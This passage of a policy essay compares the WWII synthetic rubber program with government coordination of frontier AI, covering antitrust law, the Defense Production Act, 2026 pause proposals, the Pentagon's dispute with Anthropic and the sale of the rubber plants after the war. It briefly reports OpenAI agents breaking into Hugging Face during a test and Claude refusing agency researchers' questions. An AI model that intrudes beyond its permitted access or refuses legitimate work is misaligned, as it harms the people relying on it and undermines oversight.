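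There is a stronger case for the narrower charge that the partnership slowed the technology's arrival. Jersey Standard used its patents to pressure Goodrich and Goodyear. Solo also found that before the Munich agreement of September 1938, IG Farben appears to have resisted licensing Buna in the United States, or even looking for licensees, despite its promises to Jersey Standard. On October 31, 1938, a Jersey Standard committee recorded that the German government would now let the two sides discuss technical details.

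IG Farben answered to the German government, while Jersey Standard treated their partnership as ordinary business. IG Farben shared in research and licensing in the United States, but the Americans had no rights to the processes inside Germany and needed specific permission to see research there. Solo thought the Nazis could well have given up commercial benefits for a strategic advantage. He did not think this required Jersey Standard's managers to sympathize with the Nazis, since the managers were probably absorbed in business and engineering. He thought it was the government's job to judge the strategic side of such deals.

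Later writers have not settled the dispute. Solo declined to choose between the company's defenders and its critics. American Affairs considers the purchase of the patents lucky for the Allies and treats Arnold's testimony mainly as political damage to the rubber program. Field is harder on the company, but he also blames Jones for much of the shortage. On this evidence, the cartel probably caused some delay before 1939, and the government caused most of the delay after that.

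### Agreements between competitors today

Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", meaning the court does not ask why the companies made them.

An agreement to pause AI development could easily fall into the second category. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such an agreement is, in form, a promise between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as a simple limit on output, the companies could not defend it by proving that it had made anyone safer.

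A safety justification might not help AI companies under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who do not have to follow a federal decision not to prosecute.

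The antitrust risk of a pause depends largely on how the companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until everyone meets agreed safety standards. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A contract among the companies carries high risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

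Felstead points out that companies will trust a pause only if it has firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties, but a prosecutor would use those same features to prove that competitors had an agreement. A vague understanding would be safer in court but much easier to cheat on.

Joint research gets more favorable treatment. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, courts must judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and members who notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. The act would have suited the rubber companies' technical committees well, but Holland & Knight calls its protection partial. It does not generally cover promises to restrict members' other research, so AI companies could use it to develop a test for dangerous models together, but probably not to agree to train fewer such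 models.

Companies can also rely on official guidance, within limits. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems for competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that reports of AI incidents or weaknesses in models are similar enough for the same reasoning to apply. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much closer to what companies compete over.

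According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the agencies' broader guidelines on collaboration. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one two months after the comment period closed in May. New guidelines would show companies what federal officials intend to prosecute. They might influence a judge, but they would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

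### Voluntary agreements for national defense

The nearest modern equivalent of Biddle's approval is section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets competitors cooperate at the government's request and gives them a defense in later antitrust cases. Unlike the act's compulsory powers, it depends on the companies' consent. The process has five main steps.

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose, in the words of the U.S. Code, "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
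2. A government agency sponsors the agreement and meets with the companies to draft it. Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency keeps a transcript of every meeting and opens it to the public as far as the rules require.
3. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) approves the certificate and sends it to the attorney general.
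4. The attorney general consults the chair of the FTC. The agreement can take effect only if the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive one, or none at all, could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.
5. The companies write plans of action, which set out how they will carry out the agreement. The Justice Department reviews each plan in the same way.

A company that stays within the agreement and the plan has a defense in civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law. White & Case (2020) note that today's defense is stronger than earlier versions and places a lighter burden on companies. They can still be sued, though, and may have to show a court that they kept to the terms. The defense fails if the other side proves that a company acted in order to break antitrust law.

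The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump authorized the Department of Health and Human Services to arrange voluntary agreements with companies. The Congressional Research Service describes a FEMA draft that would have created a committee of officials and company representatives to work on distributing medical supplies. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020) cleared FEMA's agreement that August, almost five months after Trump's order. The department published another notice on the review of plans of action in October 2021.

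Arranging voluntary agreements on nuclear fuel took longer. An executive order of May 2025 directed the secretary of energy to seek them, and the Department of Energy wrote its own rule for making them. The Department of Justice (2026) cleared the plans of action in April 2026, eleven months after the order. Officials who wanted an AI agreement ready for an emergency would therefore need to start work on it well beforehand.

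Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it, but the act's expiry clause exempts section 708. In the April 2026 notice, the Justice Department was still using section 708.

Like the rubber pool, the pandemic and nuclear agreements were meant to increase or organize supply. AI companies could probably justify joint security work or safety testing the same way. An agreement to develop advanced AI more slowly would be much harder to justify, because officials would have to argue that having less of it made the country safer. They would also need the president's support, and according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026.

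### What AI companies asked for in 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with a report published a day earlier, in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules and private companies should not act alone.

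The following month, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose wording Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

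Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more cautiously that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in what AI models can do, but not a halt to training. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian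 ones.

Antitrust law mostly affects the proposed limits on AI progress. Holland & Knight report that Amodei suggested restricting the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each would limit a rival's main work. According to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express, he wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He mentioned government mediation as another route, but thought regulation covering every American frontier company would work best because it would bind those that refused to cooperate.

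People disagree about how narrow the request is. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. He and Amodei could both be right, since rivals can probably discuss dangerous behavior in their models under existing law but might need a waiver to agree to train them more slowly.

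### How officials responded

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, answered within days. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep out newcomers while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts in Congress.

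Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law had room for cooperation on safety, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern, and was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also ask the department whether it expects to challenge a proposed arrangement, and it answers in a business review letter. Two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also saw no need for an exemption.

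These answers cover the sharing of safety information fairly well but offer little to companies that want to agree on the pace of development. Kanter said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. That is true of many products, but it does not address Amodei's worry that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful rival.

The rubber program also supports Ferguson's suspicion, since smaller tire companies waited weeks for the Big Four's compounding data. A government that approved an AI agreement could require the members to admit newcomers on equal terms and publish what they agreed. Section 708 already requires some openness through transcripts and reviews, whereas Biddle's approval led to at least one secret agreement.

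A law could avoid the need for a waiver. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at certain capability levels, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring with one another. He called this the cleanest solution, but in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to act.

In November, Amodei moved toward legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a federal law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI could be used to build its successors, and broader rules on pace. He added that complying with such a law should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause (quoted in TheZvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). There was still no public sign that either antitrust agency had granted a waiver.

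## What power a government has over firms that already lead

Permission to cooperate does little if companies would rather not, or will cooperate only on terms that officials dislike. In 1942 the government could offer the rubber companies far more than permission, because they needed its money, orders, steel and stock of natural rubber. Leading AI companies need fewer things from Washington and can get most of them elsewhere.

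### Why the rubber companies accepted direction

Jersey Standard had wanted government involvement from the beginning. Solo writes that the cooperative company it planned in 1939 was also meant for an emergency. If officials suddenly wanted a rubber industry at any cost, the cooperative would be ready to do what they asked and collect their subsidies.

The company had a good commercial reason to want a public backer. Natural rubber sold for 18 to 20 cents a pound in the summer of 1940, according to Time's *Foreign Trade* (1940), while the synthetic rubber GR-S still cost buyers 36 cents in early 1943. A private plant would have lost its customers as soon as ships could safely bring natural rubber from Singapore.

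The RFC could carry that risk. By March 7, 1942, it and its subsidiaries had authorized almost $11.5 billion in war loans and commitments, according to a letter to the president and Congress from the Commerce Department (1942). The roughly $600 million committed to synthetic rubber by that September was about a twentieth of that amount. RFC directors and staff also ran the subsidiaries, so the same people decided whether to build a plant and whether to buy what it made.

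The government's hold over the tire companies was stronger because it also sold them rubber. A company that ran a GR-S plant made rubber that belonged to the government, then had to buy rubber from the government to make tires. Goodyear therefore depended on the government for both its plant contract and its rubber.

After Pearl Harbor, a company could not build a plant with money alone, because the War Production Board decided who got steel, copper and compressors. Outsiders at the 1942 Senate hearings had engineering plans, financing and most of their material, but an exasperated senator said "they are blocked right here." Officials could also give orders to companies that had no rubber contract, as when they made whiskey distillers switch to industrial alcohol.

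The government gained control of natural rubber more slowly. At the end of 1939 the country had only 125,800 tons in stock, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, less than half of what it had held in the early 1930s. Shortly before the war, Britain agreed to trade 90,000 tons of rubber for 500,000 bales of American cotton (*Functions of Rubber Reserve*, 1947). Japanese buyers had been outbidding American importers for weeks when the Rubber Reserve Company entered the open market in July 1940. Its first purchases helped push the price to 20 cents, and it withdrew.

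Before Japan took the rubber plantations, the government was one bidder among several and had little power over anyone. Afterward, the government owned a reserve that nobody could replace. Tire makers still had to blend natural rubber into heavy tires, so they depended on the government for it. Conant and colleagues calculated that without synthetic rubber the country's stocks would run out during 1943, so even reluctant tire companies had a reason to make the program work.

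### What the government seized

The government took patents outright only where it could treat them as enemy property. According to the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records*, the Alien Property Custodian's first vesting order transferred IG Farben's interests in Jasco and another Jersey Standard affiliate to the state. The order also took every patent in the name of the Standard-I.G. Company, the subsidiary through which Jersey Standard licensed German processes.

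A presidential order of July 1942 let the Custodian "direct, manage, supervise, control or vest" foreign interests in patents. *Enemy Patents*, co-written by an economist on the Custodian's staff, reports that he took care not to disturb genuine American rights. He also let seized companies keep managing the patents they needed.

*Cartels and Enemy Property* explains that an American owner could sue to recover property the Custodian had taken by mistake. Jersey Standard sued, and in the case Wyzanski decided, it asked for many hundreds of oil-processing patents as well as the Buna ones. Seizure worked against Jersey Standard because its title came from Germany, but it would not have worked against Goodrich, which had invented its own rubber.

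The government seized only the patents by force. For everything else, it relied on companies having no other source of money, materials or rubber. That advantage was greatest in 1942 and would shrink when the war ended and the plantations reopened.

### Money and customers

AI companies do not need a government financier like Jesse Jones to pay for their plants. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Much of this spending is for AI data centers, though some pays for warehouses and ordinary computing.

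Federal spending on AI is far smaller. The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones. The four companies planned to spend more than fifty times that. Even the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell estimate for an Apollo-scale program would be less than a seventh of what the companies planned.

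A government could gain more power over the leading AI firms if their private funding ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on larger technology companies, and Pham, in the Hamiltonian Journal, cites an OpenAI projection that it would spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029. If a company with such large spending plans suddenly ran short of lenders, it would be in roughly the position of Jersey Standard in 1939. Officials would then have a short time to set terms, much as Jones did in May 1941.

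The state is also a minor customer. Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In July 2025 the Defense Department had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spent in a single year, $200 million would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The real share is probably higher because agencies also buy AI through cloud companies and contractors, but the companies do not publish a total. It is still far below the government's share of GR-S purchases, since the government bought the whole output.

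### Chips, land, power and clearances

The US government has strong power over advanced chips, but mainly over the companies that sell them abroad. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. An American AI developer needs no such license to buy chips for a data center in Texas, though it would need officials' goodwill to put the same chips in some foreign countries. Strict export limits may even help American developers by leaving them more chips to buy.

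Federal land is useful to AI companies, but they can also build on private land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers, including Oak Ridge, where the Army built uranium plants during the war. Such sites may offer power lines and quicker permits.

Electricity gives a government more leverage, because the companies are short of it and cannot simply pay to skip the wait. Pham cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers will need 165 percent more power by 2030, and he puts the cost of the extra energy infrastructure at $1.4 trillion over five years.

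In August 2026 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) explains that the Energy Department can now block purchases of such equipment, attach conditions to them, or set rules for equipment already in use. Its lawyers expect large data center projects to face extra scrutiny.

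That order concerns foreign suppliers and threats to the grid, so it would not let officials refuse an AI company a transformer because they disliked its safety tests. State regulators, utilities and regional grid operators make most decisions about who gets connected, and some companies have installed their own gas turbines. To trade electricity for cooperation, the federal government would probably have to offer new supply, because it does not control enough of the existing supply to withhold it.

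A government has complete control over security clearances. A company cannot do classified work without cleared staff and approved buildings, and it may not learn which foreign agents are after its models unless an intelligence agency tells it. This control matters more when companies want government protection. Aschenbrenner expects them to need it desperately, but for now they can sell to businesses and the public without it.

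Patents would be the easiest thing for the government to obtain and among the least useful. A federal statute already lets it use any American patent and leaves the owner to sue for reasonable compensation. But AI companies' most valuable knowledge is in their code, model weights and staff expertise, and no foreign enemy has a stake in it that an alien property custodian could seize.

The federal government also lacks power over foreign firms. Solo pointed out that Washington could control Jersey Standard's licensing but not IG Farben's, although both affected American industry. Washington has the same difficulty with Chinese developers whose models Americans can download.

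### The Defense Production Act

If persuasion failed, officials would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed early in the Korean War. The act contains powers over materials and money that resemble those of the Second World War. It also provides for voluntary agreements between competitors, which the administration has authorized for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

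Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials and services, though the act limits how far he may control the ordinary civilian market. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large company, but its managers also face up to a year in prison. The act protects a company that obeys from damages claims by customers whose orders it delayed.

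The Defense Production Act's financial powers come closest to what the Reconstruction Finance Corporation did. They let the government buy goods, promise to buy them, lend money and guarantee loans. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (Frudd, 2026) describes an October 22 memorandum in which Trump told the defense secretary to use these tools to expand oil production, storage and pipelines. Trump waived some of the act's usual requirements. He had already invoked the act in April for coal, liquefied natural gas and gas transmission.

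A separate executive order gave the interior and energy secretaries independent authority to use some of the act's energy powers, alongside the commerce secretary, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act*. An administration could use the same tools to pay for power plants beside data centers. That would be the closest modern equivalent of the 1941 bargain, although none of the oil and gas memoranda included a request to AI companies.

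In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. He blames the widening definition of national defense. If he is right, that definition is unlikely to stop a president from using the act on AI. The harder legal questions concern what officials could make an AI company do.

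The government has already used the Defense Production Act to collect information. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The following January, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration would soon require them to submit safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

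### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department threatened to go further in February 2026. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to keep contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that officials said they might use the Defense Production Act to get what they wanted, or might label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic's model as essential and the other treated the company as a danger.

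It is doubtful that the act could have settled the dispute. A priority order might well have forced Anthropic to sell the military its existing service ahead of other customers. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, a supplier may reject such an order if it does not supply the item, or if the buyer refuses its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted model. Officials could have answered that removing a contract term does not create a new product. That argument would have been harder to make if the model itself refused some requests and Anthropic had to retrain it.

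The government apparently never tested this, as by early December it had not publicly used the act to compel any AI developer. Instead, on March 3 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two other laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic won one of its two lawsuits. In August a federal court in California threw out the exclusion under one law, holding that the law requires a hostile motive. The judge also found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

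On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The majority thought it was enough that Claude, Anthropic's model, might fail the military at a critical moment, whatever the company intended. Officials had shown that Claude refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found that the government excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

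National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that officials could now use supply-chain law against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with government operations. This new power extends beyond the government's own purchases, because contractors may also have to remove the product from their defense work.

Yet Anthropic kept its terms, so Hegseth did not get what he had asked for, and the Pentagon gave up the model. Shutting out a supplier punishes it but also leaves the buyer without the product. Jones could hardly have shut Jersey Standard out of the rubber program in 1942, because he had no other source of its know-how. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because other companies were willing to sell it similar models, and Anthropic could withstand the loss of its business because it had many other customers.

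### What Washington has arranged

The government's arrangements with AI companies are mostly voluntary. The executive order behind the Genesis Mission applies to the Energy Department and its laboratories, not to companies. In December 2025 the department announced collaboration agreements with twenty-four organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that joins may lend its models or computers to government scientists, but the order gives officials no say over the models the company develops for itself.

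In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system that let the government examine leading models before release, apparently because of new models' hacking abilities. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic signed one day before the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work that used Anthropic's products.

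Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord, which Trump called "self-policing," as a single page with four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and would try to keep them out of systems they should not enter. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would examine them, and a board committee would oversee the other three layers.

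The companies set some dates for the promises when they met administration officials on December 3, according to a White House statement summarized in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
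| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These commitments are definite enough for a journalist to check in February. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published text includes no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit. A company that broke the accord would lose some reputation and perhaps some goodwill, whereas the companies that ran the government's rubber plants were using its property and money.

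Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, in early October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, in early 2027. Clayton said that its first meeting had produced "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models.

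The Force imposes no obligations on companies, but its report could lead to rules that do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites reports that the Force's charter raises the question of whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Clayton has pointed to the Federal Reserve's and the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight of risk management as a model. Those agencies have examiners and legal penalties, so copying them would go far beyond the accord.

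Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan had no lasting authority from Congress. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until the accord has that force, officials are asking companies for things the companies had mostly said they were willing to do.

### Tons of rubber and targets for AI

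Even a government with the RFC's power would have to decide what to order. The rubber program had an unusually convenient product. GR-S followed one recipe, one buyer took all of it, and anyone could tell whether a plant had met its target by weighing its output. Testers could cut a sample, vulcanize it and compare it with the last batch.

Tonnage was still an imperfect goal, as the unused GR-S of 1944 showed. It accurately measured rubber output but not how many trucks had tires. Officials could see the gap because tires are also easy to count.

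A target such as "build AGI" has no unit of measurement comparable to a ton of rubber. Researchers disagree about the definition, and companies would train their models toward any test that officials chose. A model can score well on a test and still do badly at work that the test left out. The government would also be one buyer among millions, so it could not rely on its own purchases to reveal whether a company had met the target.

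The accord sets a vague safety goal. The companies promised controls to ensure that models do not enter technical systems "in unexpected ways," and two honest auditors could easily disagree about which ways were expected. Companies will also write the minimum standards themselves.

Someone who favors coordination could reply that officials can set targets for things inspectors can count, without having to specify intelligence or safety as a whole. Computing power is the clearest example. If a data center has 100,000 chips and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the whole site performs 10^20 a second and would reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had, and how long it had run them on one model, could estimate the size of the training run without reading any code.

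Security and safety procedures can also have targets of this kind, but a company could meet every target without doing what officials intended.

| Possible target | What inspectors could count | How a company might meet it and miss the point |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on computing power for each training run | Chips, electricity and running time | Get more ability from the same computation with a better method |
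| Protection of model weights | People and machines with access; the results of staged break-ins | Guard the weights well but lose the training method to a departing employee |
| Outside testing before release | Days of testing and the access testers had | Use the model heavily inside the company before testing begins |
| Reports of dangerous incidents | Reports filed, compared with the company's records | Define "incident" narrowly or fail to look for any |
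| A minimum share of computing power for safety research | Chip-hours by project | Label ordinary research as safety work |

The comparison with rubber should not rest on measurement alone. The rubber program also had trouble with measurement, on a smaller scale, and officials managed by watching several numbers at once. An AI agency could combine a limit on computing power with tests of what the finished model can do, so if a company found a much better method, the improvement would show up in the test results.

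However, the targets in the table are mostly minimum standards or limits, which would suit a government that wanted companies to be careful or slow down better than one that wanted a particular invention by a particular date. Officials would also have to revise chip counts often as methods improve, whereas a 1942 official could leave the recipe for GR-S alone for most of the war.

Officials who settled on targets like these would still need a way to make companies accept them. They could write the targets into deals for federal land or for power plants the government had helped pay for, as the RFC wrote its terms into leases. A company that badly needed electricity might agree, but one with its own turbines and $65 billion in annual sales could refuse, and the government would then need a law from Congress.

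## How the plants went back to private owners

The RFC's leases to the rubber companies ran for five years, and officials had tried to make the wartime patent agreements provide for later buyers of the plants. The government nevertheless kept most of the industry until 1955, when nearly all of the GR-S and butadiene plants went to companies that were already running them.

### Ten years of government rubber

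In 1946 an interagency committee sorted the plants into an efficient "basic" group and a "fringe". It wanted to sell the fringe plants for whatever they would fetch. It would sell the basic plants, in large enough numbers to start a strong private industry, to buyers who promised to keep making rubber. The government would then stop production completely. Solo reports that the committee rejected selling the basic plants piecemeal because the government would have ended up competing with the first buyers.

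Buyers dismantled the fringe plants or used them for specialties such as rubber-based paint. DuPont bought the neoprene plant, and chemical companies bought four of the five styrene plants because styrene had many other uses. Only Phillips Petroleum seemed eager to buy butadiene and GR-S plants in those years. Natural rubber was arriving from Asia again, and a private owner would have had to survive any fall in its price.

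The government also thought it too dangerous to let the industry close. In February 1947 Truman asked Congress to extend the wartime controls on rubber, according to the Truman Library (1947). In the Rubber Act of 1948, Congress declared that the country needed enough synthetic capacity for an emergency and that a "free, competitive" industry would best serve its security. These aims were hard to combine. Congress forbade the sale of the plants in the act, but declared that government ownership should end when national security allowed.

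In a January 1950 message, Truman argued that the country could not practically store enough natural rubber for every emergency, so it needed nearly a million tons of synthetic capacity, some of it idle (American Presidency Project, 1950). GR-S probably could not compete with natural rubber that sold for much less. Truman therefore wanted GR-S to make up at least a quarter of the combined use of the two rubbers, and at least 200,000 long tons a year. He also wanted to keep the power to make manufacturers use it. If private owners ran the plants under such a rule, the government would have to keep them from overcharging customers who had no choice.

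With his message, the president sent his assistant John Steelman's plan for selling the plants. Running one GR-S plant would take more than $2.5 million in working capital, and Steelman expected few companies to have both the money and the skill. His plan offered easier terms to smaller companies and shifted some of the early risk to the government. It limited how much capacity one company could buy and, unless the president made an exception, barred a company from owning three successive stages of production, presumably butadiene, GR-S and rubber goods. Patent owners could charge a "reasonable" royalty after the war, and Steelman wanted officials to agree with them on the highest reasonable rate and advertise it to bidders.

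Truman signed an extension of the Rubber Act on June 24, 1950, and North Korea invaded the South the next day. The government reopened its idle plants, and production rose from an annual rate of 270,000 tons in January 1950 to 850,000 two years later, according to a message from Truman (Truman Library, 1952). He asked Congress to postpone the sale of the GR-S plants because the government could run them as a single system, while independent owners might lose output through poor coordination.

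During the war, customers also bore the industry's higher costs. The government priced rubber on a "no profit-no loss" basis, so when it had to restart the expensive alcohol plants, it raised the price of GR-S from 18.5 to 26 cents a pound. At the 1952 rate of 770,000 tons a year, customers paid about $129 million more a year.

Truman was more willing to sell the two butyl plants. Demand for butyl far exceeded supply, but no private company wanted to build a plant and compete with a government that took no profit. Congress extended the Rubber Act again, to March 1954. By then Truman had left office, and Solo writes that Steelman's safeguards were "destined to be ignored".

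### The law and the bidding

In 1953 the RFC sent President Eisenhower a plan to leave the rubber business. According to Time, government plants had supplied nearly two-thirds of the 1.26 million long tons of rubber that Americans used in 1952. The magazine later reported that officials were asking $350 million for the remaining twenty-eight plants, about $200 million less than they had cost to build.

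Congress passed the Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act that August. The act, set out in the United States Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014), created a temporary commission to invite proposals for at least six months and then negotiate for at least seven. The commission had to get "full fair value", foster a competitive industry, give small businesses a fair chance to buy the rubber, and protect national security. Bidders did not need experience making rubber, and they could borrow up to 75 percent of the price from the government for as long as ten years.

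Several provisions guarded against favoritism. Commissioners and their negotiating staff could not work for a buyer for two years afterwards, and faced a fine or up to a year in prison if they did. The attorney general had to review the whole program for antitrust problems. Each contract would take effect unless either house of Congress voted against it within sixty days.

By May 1954 the commission had received fifty-six proposals from thirty-five potential buyers. In January 1955 it recommended sales covering 689,600 tons of GR-S capacity and 90,000 tons of butyl, above Congress's minimums of 500,000 and 43,000. The bids for butadiene plants varied the most.

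| Butadiene plant | Buyer | Other bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Port Neches, Texas | Goodrich-Gulf and Texas-U.S. Chemicals | Allied Chemical & Dye; W. R. Grace |
| Houston, Texas | Food Machinery & Chemical | Allied Chemical & Dye; Goodrich-Gulf; Goodyear; Sinclair; W. R. Grace |
| Baytown, Texas | Humble Oil | Food Machinery & Chemical |
| Lake Charles, Louisiana | Petroleum Chemicals | Merck with Climax Molybdenum |
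| Torrance, California | Shell | Dow; Edwin Pauley; Standard Oil of California |
| Baton Rouge, Louisiana | Copolymer Corporation | None |
| Borger, Texas | Phillips | None |
| El Segundo, California | Standard Oil of California | None |

Solo counts seven of these eight buyers as connected with the earlier operation of the plants they bought. The exception was evidently the buyer of the Houston plant, which Sinclair had run and lost.

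The GR-S plants drew even less competition. Each received one bid, from the rubber company or companies that ran it, except the Los Angeles plant. Shell also bid for that plant, because it wanted to keep the styrene, butadiene and GR-S stages there together, and won. Jersey Standard and its affiliates were the only bidders for the butyl plants.

Some members of Congress introduced resolutions to stop the sale to Shell. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency recommended against the resolutions in its *Adverse report on resolutions disapproving proposed sale to Shell Chemical Corp*, which included minority views. The House Committee on Armed Services also opposed blocking the sale.

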